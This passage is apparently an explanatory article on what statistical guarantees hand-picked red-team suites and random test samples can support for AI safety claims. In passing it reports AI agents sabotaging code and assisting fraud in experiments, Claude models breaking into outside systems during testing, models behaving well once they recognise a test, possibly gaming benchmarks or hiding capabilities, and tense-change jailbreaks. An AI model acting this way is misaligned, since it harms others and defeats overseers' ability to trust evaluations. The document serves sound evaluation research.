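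In one experiment, Paccagnan and colleagues drew a region meant to contain the later state of an oscillator, a simple vibrating system, whose starting state was uncertain. They generated 2,000 random end states, used 200 to make the first region, and used Pick-to-Learn to pick from the other 1,800. With β = 1%, the bound on the probability of a state landing outside the region averaged 3.4% over 20,000 repetitions. By the equation, this corresponds to about 36 or 37 picked states.

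The first experiment compared Pick-to-Learn with two methods that set part of the data aside for testing or calibration. When all three gave about the same guarantee, the typical Pick-to-Learn region had an area of 0.362, compared with 0.406 and 0.410 for the others. A smaller region is more useful because it predicts the end state more precisely. In a second experiment, which tuned a simple controller on 128 random scenarios, the bound averaged 29.4% while the true failure rate averaged 16.4%, so the bound can be well above the true rate when data are scarce.

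The main drawback is repeated testing and retraining. In the filter example, the company would train 30 times and run about 60,000 tests. Paccagnan and colleagues reduce the work by starting each retraining from the previous design, and similar guarantees hold if each round adds several scenarios. In *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026) address cases where even running one test takes a lot of resources. They predict which scenario the design handles worst and test only that one. They then use a separate random sample to assess how reliable the predictions are, and raise the final bound to allow for errors.

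If Pick-to-Learn's loop stops only when every scenario is on the list, k equals N and the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. If the company tries several training methods and keeps the best result, it has to multiply β by the number of methods it tried.

### Why this kind of picking is safe

A procedure that deliberately picks the worst scenarios from a pool can give a guarantee that a handwritten list can't, because the pool was i.i.d. before the picking started and the scenarios left over still serve as a test.

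Suppose that Pick-to-Learn starts with 643 random days and stops after picking three. There are about 44 million possible groups of three. If the plan produced by a given group fails on more than 5% of future days, the chance that it passes all the other 640 days is at most $0.95^{640}$, or about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, because those days are independent of the three that shaped it. Multiplying by 44 million shows that the chance of any group producing such a plan and passing all its other 640 days is at most about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, or one in four million. This calculation covers every group, so the bound holds however the procedure chooses among them.

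This argument holds even if a person picks the days, as long as a fixed procedure turns the picked days into a plan. If the planner picks three of 643 days without deciding beforehand how many to pick, the bound is 5.7% for β = 10⁻⁶. With Pick-to-Learn's fixed rule, the bound is 3.8%.

The rule does better because it has the preference property, which means that if someone deleted any of the unpicked days and ran the procedure again, it would pick the same three. A person who looks through the pool might well choose differently the second time. *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, 2026) proves that no better bound follows from this property alone. The proof relies on the random draw when it treats every group of k scenarios as equally likely to be the picked one, which holds only if the order of the scenarios carries no information.

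If experts write the 643 days themselves, the factor $0.95^{640}$ is no longer justified, because the leftover days are not independent draws. A bad plan could pass all of them if the experts forgot the same conditions in all 643 days.

### Covering every case by hand

Experts can do without random sampling if they know how quickly the result changes from one case to the next. They first give each test a safety margin instead of a pass or fail. For the evacuation, the margin is the clearance time T minus the time the town needs. The plan fails when the margin is negative.

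Suppose that the margin changes by at most L for each unit of distance between cases, and that every possible case δ lies within a distance r of some tested case δ′. Then

$$\text{margin}(\delta)\;\ge\;\text{margin}(\delta')-L\,r .$$

If every test has a margin of at least L·r, no case can fail. This guarantee has no tolerance ε and no β because nothing in the argument is random. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) describe this approach in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* as one of the main ways to get guarantees from data, and note that it replaces i.i.d. samples with a grid of tests.

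Suppose the town's evacuation time depends on the rainfall, the number of people at home and the share of households without a car, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Let the distance between two cases be their largest difference on any scale. With r = 0.05, each test covers an interval of length 0.1 on every scale, so ten values per scale are enough, and three scales require 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 tests. If L is 8 hours per unit, every test needs a margin of at least 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes.

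Samari and colleagues point out that the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 20 scales instead of three, the same grid needs 10²⁰ tests, which would take about three billion years at a thousand per second. Halving r to allow a smaller margin multiplies the number of tests by 8 in three dimensions and by about a million in 20.

The guarantee also depends on L and on the list of scales. Closing a bridge can suddenly lengthen the evacuation, so the planners would need one grid with the bridge open and another with it closed. If they forget the bridge, the grid doesn't cover its closure. And if they estimate L from the tests instead of deriving it from how traffic flows, they could miss a steep change between two grid points.

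For prompts, nobody knows a useful L. If the margin is measured with a harm score and the distance by how many words differ, L would have to let the score move across most of its range in one step, because changing a single word can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. No test could then have a large enough margin to guarantee anything about its neighbours. Representing prompts as points in a space of meanings doesn't solve the problem either. Two prompts that lie close together can still get opposite responses, as happens in attacks that only change the tense of a request, and a grid in 384 dimensions with r = 0.05 would need 10³⁸⁴ tests.

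### Adding a random sample to a hand-picked search

For AI models, then, a bound on the failure rate needs a random draw at some stage. But random sampling can't replace a hand-picked search, because an expert who suspects a weakness can test it at once, while random tests may never reach it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) likewise presents random draws from traffic as a complement to red-teaming, and says that such draws can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

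A company should use both red-team search and random testing when it has to decide whether a failure rate is low enough and can run enough random tests to detect failures at that rate. For a rate of one in a thousand, this means about 3,000 random tests, all without a failure. The search should come first. The developers then fix the failures it found, freeze the model, and draw a fresh random sample to bound the failure rate.

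If a single failure would be a disaster, the tolerable failure rate may be one in ten million or less, and showing that the rate is that low would take about 30 million random tests with no failures. A smaller random sample can still reveal common failures that the experts overlooked, but most of the effort should go into the search. The search alone is enough if the developers only want to find failures to fix or check whether an old failure has come back.

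Random draws can also show how much a discovered failure matters. Once the office tower's planners find that their plan fails when a stairway is blocked, they can estimate how often that will happen without simulating more fires. They can draw 300 past emergencies at random from the fire service's records and count those with a blocked stairway. If there are 24, the plan would have failed in about 8% of emergencies.

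## Reporting what a hand-picked suite shows

The office planners can count blocked stairways in the fire service's records only because somebody first thought of them. A red team's purpose is to find weaknesses like this, which random tests may never reach.

Red-teaming began in the military and computer security, and it wasn't meant to produce a failure rate. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites Wood and Duggan's view that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about the weaknesses they know of. Chouldechova and colleagues also describe its traditional use as qualitative, to learn which weaknesses a system has and which attacks work. A red team can do that by reporting ten working attacks without a failure rate.

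### A failure needs no sampling assumption

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experimental scenarios in which AI agents sabotaged code and assisted fraud. These results show that the models can behave this way, regardless of how the researchers chose the scenarios. Case studies can't establish how often the models would do so in ordinary work.

The failure does have to be genuine. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model can produce a certain harmful output under some method of attack with the hypothesis that it can't under any. If a testing procedure would report a reproduced failure for every model that can fail and for only one in 100 that can't, she calculates that such a report multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 100. If it would report one for only half the models that can fail, the factor is 50. A clean result hardly changes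 the odds when the failure is so rare that most models capable of it would also pass.

A single failure proves that a model can fail, but it is much weaker evidence about how often the model fails, and it can even favour a lower failure rate. Suppose a model fails once in 520 independent prompts, and its true failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. The chance of exactly one failure is only 2.8% at the 1% rate, where we should expect about five, and 19% at the 0.5% rate. The result therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of about seven.

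Finding some failures also doesn't show that there are no others. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. The first three incidents were real regardless of how Anthropic searched, but the fourth shows that finding no more was weak evidence that none remained.

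### How much a clean result should change our minds

For a red-team campaign that finds nothing, Kaur asks how much more likely this outcome was if the model is acceptable than if it is unsafe. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the campaign finds harm in an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the probability that it finds harm in an acceptable one. An acceptable model need not be perfect, so $q_0$ can be above zero. The likelihood ratio of $n$ independent clean campaigns is

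$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n .$$

The updated odds that the model is unsafe are the prior odds multiplied by Λ. Kaur also gives the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds.

Suppose a campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. An unsafe model then passes with probability 0.1 and an acceptable one with probability 0.9, so Λ is 1/9. One clean campaign therefore provides $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits of evidence. A reader who began with even odds would now put the probability that the model is unsafe at 10%.

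If the campaign finds harm in 85% of acceptable models instead, Λ is 0.10/0.15, or 2/3. Five such campaigns without a success multiply the odds by $(2/3)^5$, which is about 1/7.6, or 2.92 bits of evidence. That is less than a single campaign of the better kind provides, although both kinds succeed equally often against unsafe models.

| Procedure | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Clean trials | Odds of "unsafe" divided by | Bits |
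|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign that separates the models well | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 3.17 |
| The same, repeated | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 | 729 | 9.5 |
| Campaign that separates them poorly | 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 7.6 | 2.92 |
| Campaign that doesn't separate them | 0.9 | 0.9 | any number | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed benchmark, one prompt per trial | 0.001 | 0.0005 | about 4,400 | 9 | 3.17 |

Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula and did not measure them on real red teams. They still show why an attack success rate, which provides information about $q_1$ at most, isn't enough to judge a clean result. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI agents, requires a false-flag rate for a similar reason, pointing out that an instrument could catch every fault by flagging everything.

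How small Λ must be depends on the stakes. In Kaur's rule, if releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a good one, and the odds that the model is unsafe start out even, the evidence must divide those odds by at least 100. Two clean campaigns of the better kind divide them by only 81, so the company needs three. Readers who start from different odds can apply the same Λ to their own, which is a good reason to publish it separately from the conclusion.

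### Where the sampling assumptions return

The formula doesn't require a random sample of prompts. Because $q_1$ describes the whole campaign, an expert can choose each prompt based on the last answer, but the campaign counts as only one trial. Multiplying 3.17 bits by its hundred prompts would divide the odds by a 96-digit number, which is not credible. Raising Λ to the power $n$ requires $n$ independent campaigns. Campaigns by five testers who trained together and share notes may not be independent, because the testers may all miss the same weakness.

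The company also has to find $q_1$. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model that the testers know has the harmful capability. They run the campaign against it several times and record how often they succeed. She writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate, and that nobody can weigh a clean result without it.

Even with a reference model, a few campaigns leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose testers succeed in nine of ten independent campaigns against an unsafe model and in one of ten against an acceptable one. The observed rates are 0.9 and 0.1, but with 95% confidence for each limit, $q_1$ could be as low as 0.61 and $q_0$ as high as 0.39. At those limits, a clean campaign would divide the odds by only 1.5 instead of 9. If the testers can't estimate $q_0$ at all, Kaur advises using an upper limit on it, which makes the evidence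 look weaker.

A larger problem is that the reference model may not resemble the one under test. A model without safety training will fail in almost every campaign, so its $q_1$ will be close to 1. The new model may have a weakness in only one language, and the same testers might find it in one campaign out of ten. Using the reference model's $q_1$ would then make the clean result look far stronger than it is. The reference should be unsafe in the way the new model might be, but choosing it requires knowing the new model's possible weaknesses, which the red team is still trying to find out.

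Anthropic's search for incidents contains something close to a positive control. After finding the fourth incident, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This process found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. If the four had been a random sample of incidents, finding them all again would show with 95% confidence that the process catches at least 47% of incidents. But all four came from evaluations that one partner had built, and Anthropic already knew about them when it began the scan, so the much wider coverage is better evidence than the four rediscoveries.

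### When the model can recognise the test

Kaur notes that if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a rate measured on the reference model overstates $q_1$. Suppose half of all unsafe models recognise every test and behave well until it is over. With the rates of 0.9 and 0.1, an unsafe model then has a 55% chance of passing one campaign, and a clean result divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 1.6 instead of 9.

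Running more campaigns can't fix this, because at least half of the unsafe models will pass them all, however many the company runs. Clean results can therefore at most halve the odds that the model is unsafe. Given that the model is unsafe, the campaigns' results are no longer independent, because they all depend on whether it recognises tests. Kaur makes a similar argument about a model that adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested.

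Nobody knows how large this effect is for current models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. Training can have a similar effect even when models don't know they are being evaluated. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. If it did, an unsafe model would pass them too, so a passing score would be weak evidence of safety. Test recognition should be less of a problem for the replays of real conversations described in the previous section, since GPT-5.2 rarely took them for tests.

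### How METR weighed evidence without a random sample

Outside reviewers of AI companies' safety claims usually have to work with a mixture of evidence that nobody sampled at random. METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It supported this with its experience of earlier models, training processes it had designed to be adversarial, an assessment of the current models' behaviour, and measures that might limit any harm.

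In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered Anthropic's report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

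In Kaur's terms, that doubt is about $q_1$. If a dangerously misaligned model would probably have passed the same checks, passing them hardly changes the odds. The argument from limited capabilities doesn't depend on those checks, so METR could accept the conclusion while rejecting much of the support for it. This seems a reasonable way to treat hand-picked evidence, but the conclusion holds only for models with limited capabilities. It also depends on the models not hiding what they can do, and Anthropic acknowledges that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

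Jurkovic and her or his co-authors' access matters too when a reader decides how much weight to give the review.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different section. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

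### What to put in the report

Kaur offers a template with 22 fields for reporting a clean red-team result. Six kinds of information matter most for deciding what the result supports:

| Field | What to state |
|---|---|
| Selection rule | Who wrote or chose the tests, from what list, and which ones they removed |
| Trial unit | Whether one trial is a response, a prompt, a scenario or a whole campaign |
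| Counts | The exact numbers of trials and failures in that unit, and the number of responses per prompt |
| Dependence | Which tests share a template, author or environment, and how closely their results agree |
| Target distribution | The uses or attacks that the result is meant to cover, and any that the tests leave out |
| Claim made | The conclusion that the design supports, even if that is "no bound on the failure rate" |

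Kaur's template has a field for the kind of procedure the testers used but no separate field for the selection rule. She lists the sampling strategy among the things a company should register before testing. It belongs in the final report too, because the template also includes a Clopper–Pearson bound, and readers can't tell whether that bound means anything without knowing how the testers selected the prompts. For a hand-picked suite, the accurate entry for the bound is "not applicable".

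The report also has to identify the system, because a result for a model with its filters on doesn't carry over to the same model without them. Feffer and colleagues' questions for planning a red-team exercise include which version of the model the testers will evaluate and which safeguards are already in place.

Public reports often leave out even the counts. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures from major AI developers from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one yes-or-no harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the disclosures described the dependence between tests well enough for a reader to interpret the rate. Newer documents may do better. These omissions are easy to fix, since a company has the counts as soon as it finishes testing.

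Good reporting also includes saying when a test didn't achieve its purpose. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR said it could not set an upper limit from these tests.

### Three reports of the same clean result

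Suppose a company tests a model on 300 prompts and finds no harmful answers. Depending on where the prompts came from, it could publish one of the following invented reports. The first describes a hand-picked suite:

> Six testers wrote 300 prompts asking for help with cyberattacks, using 30 ideas with ten wordings each. They removed none after seeing the results. The model, with its usual safeguards on, answered each prompt once, and two reviewers judged none of the answers harmful. An older model that the company knows to be unsafe gave 45 harmful answers to the same prompts. The testers did not draw the prompts at random, so the company states no limit on the failure rate in use.

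The company can claim that the model passed these 300 prompts and that it resisted 45 that had worked on the older model. Chouldechova and colleagues would call these claims descriptive, because they concern only the tests the company ran. The company cannot claim a failure rate of at most 1.0%, because that would treat the prompts as random draws. It also cannot claim a rate of at most 9.5% by counting the 30 ideas as independent trials, because nobody drew the ideas at random either.

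The older model shows that the suite can detect some failures, but it doesn't give a usable value for $q_1$. Running the whole suite on one unsafe model is a single trial, and one success in one trial is compatible with a $q_1$ as low as 5%. The other 255 prompts didn't elicit a failure even from the unsafe model, so they may have been too easy to refuse.

The second report describes random draws from a written pool:

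> Experts wrote a pool of 6,000 prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The developers never saw these prompts. After the developers had frozen the model, a computer drew 300 prompts from the pool independently and uniformly at random. The model answered each once, and two reviewers judged none of the answers harmful. With 95% confidence, they would judge at most 1.0% of the model's answers to random prompts from this pool harmful. The company has not measured how closely the pool resembles real attacks.

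This supports a bound for the pool, but the company cannot present it as a bound on real attackers' success rate or claim that the pool contains no working attack. A rate of 1.0% would allow about 60 prompts that always defeat the model, any one of which would be enough for an attacker.

The third report describes random draws from real traffic:

> A computer drew 300 conversations independently and uniformly at random from a log of the 40 million that users had with the previous model in November. The log excluded business accounts. The new model, which the developers had already frozen, wrote the next answer in each conversation, and two reviewers judged none of these answers harmful. With 95% confidence, at most 1.0% of the new model's answers in such conversations are harmful by the reviewers' standard. Only about one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, so the company draws no conclusion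 about attacks.

Only this version supports a bound on ordinary use, and the bound holds only while conversations stay like those in the November log. The company cannot extend it to business accounts. It also cannot call harmful answers negligible, since 1.0% of 40 million is 400,000 a month. A company mainly worried about cyberattacks would probably learn more from the hand-picked suite, even though that suite gives no bound, because the 300 conversations may well have included no attacks.
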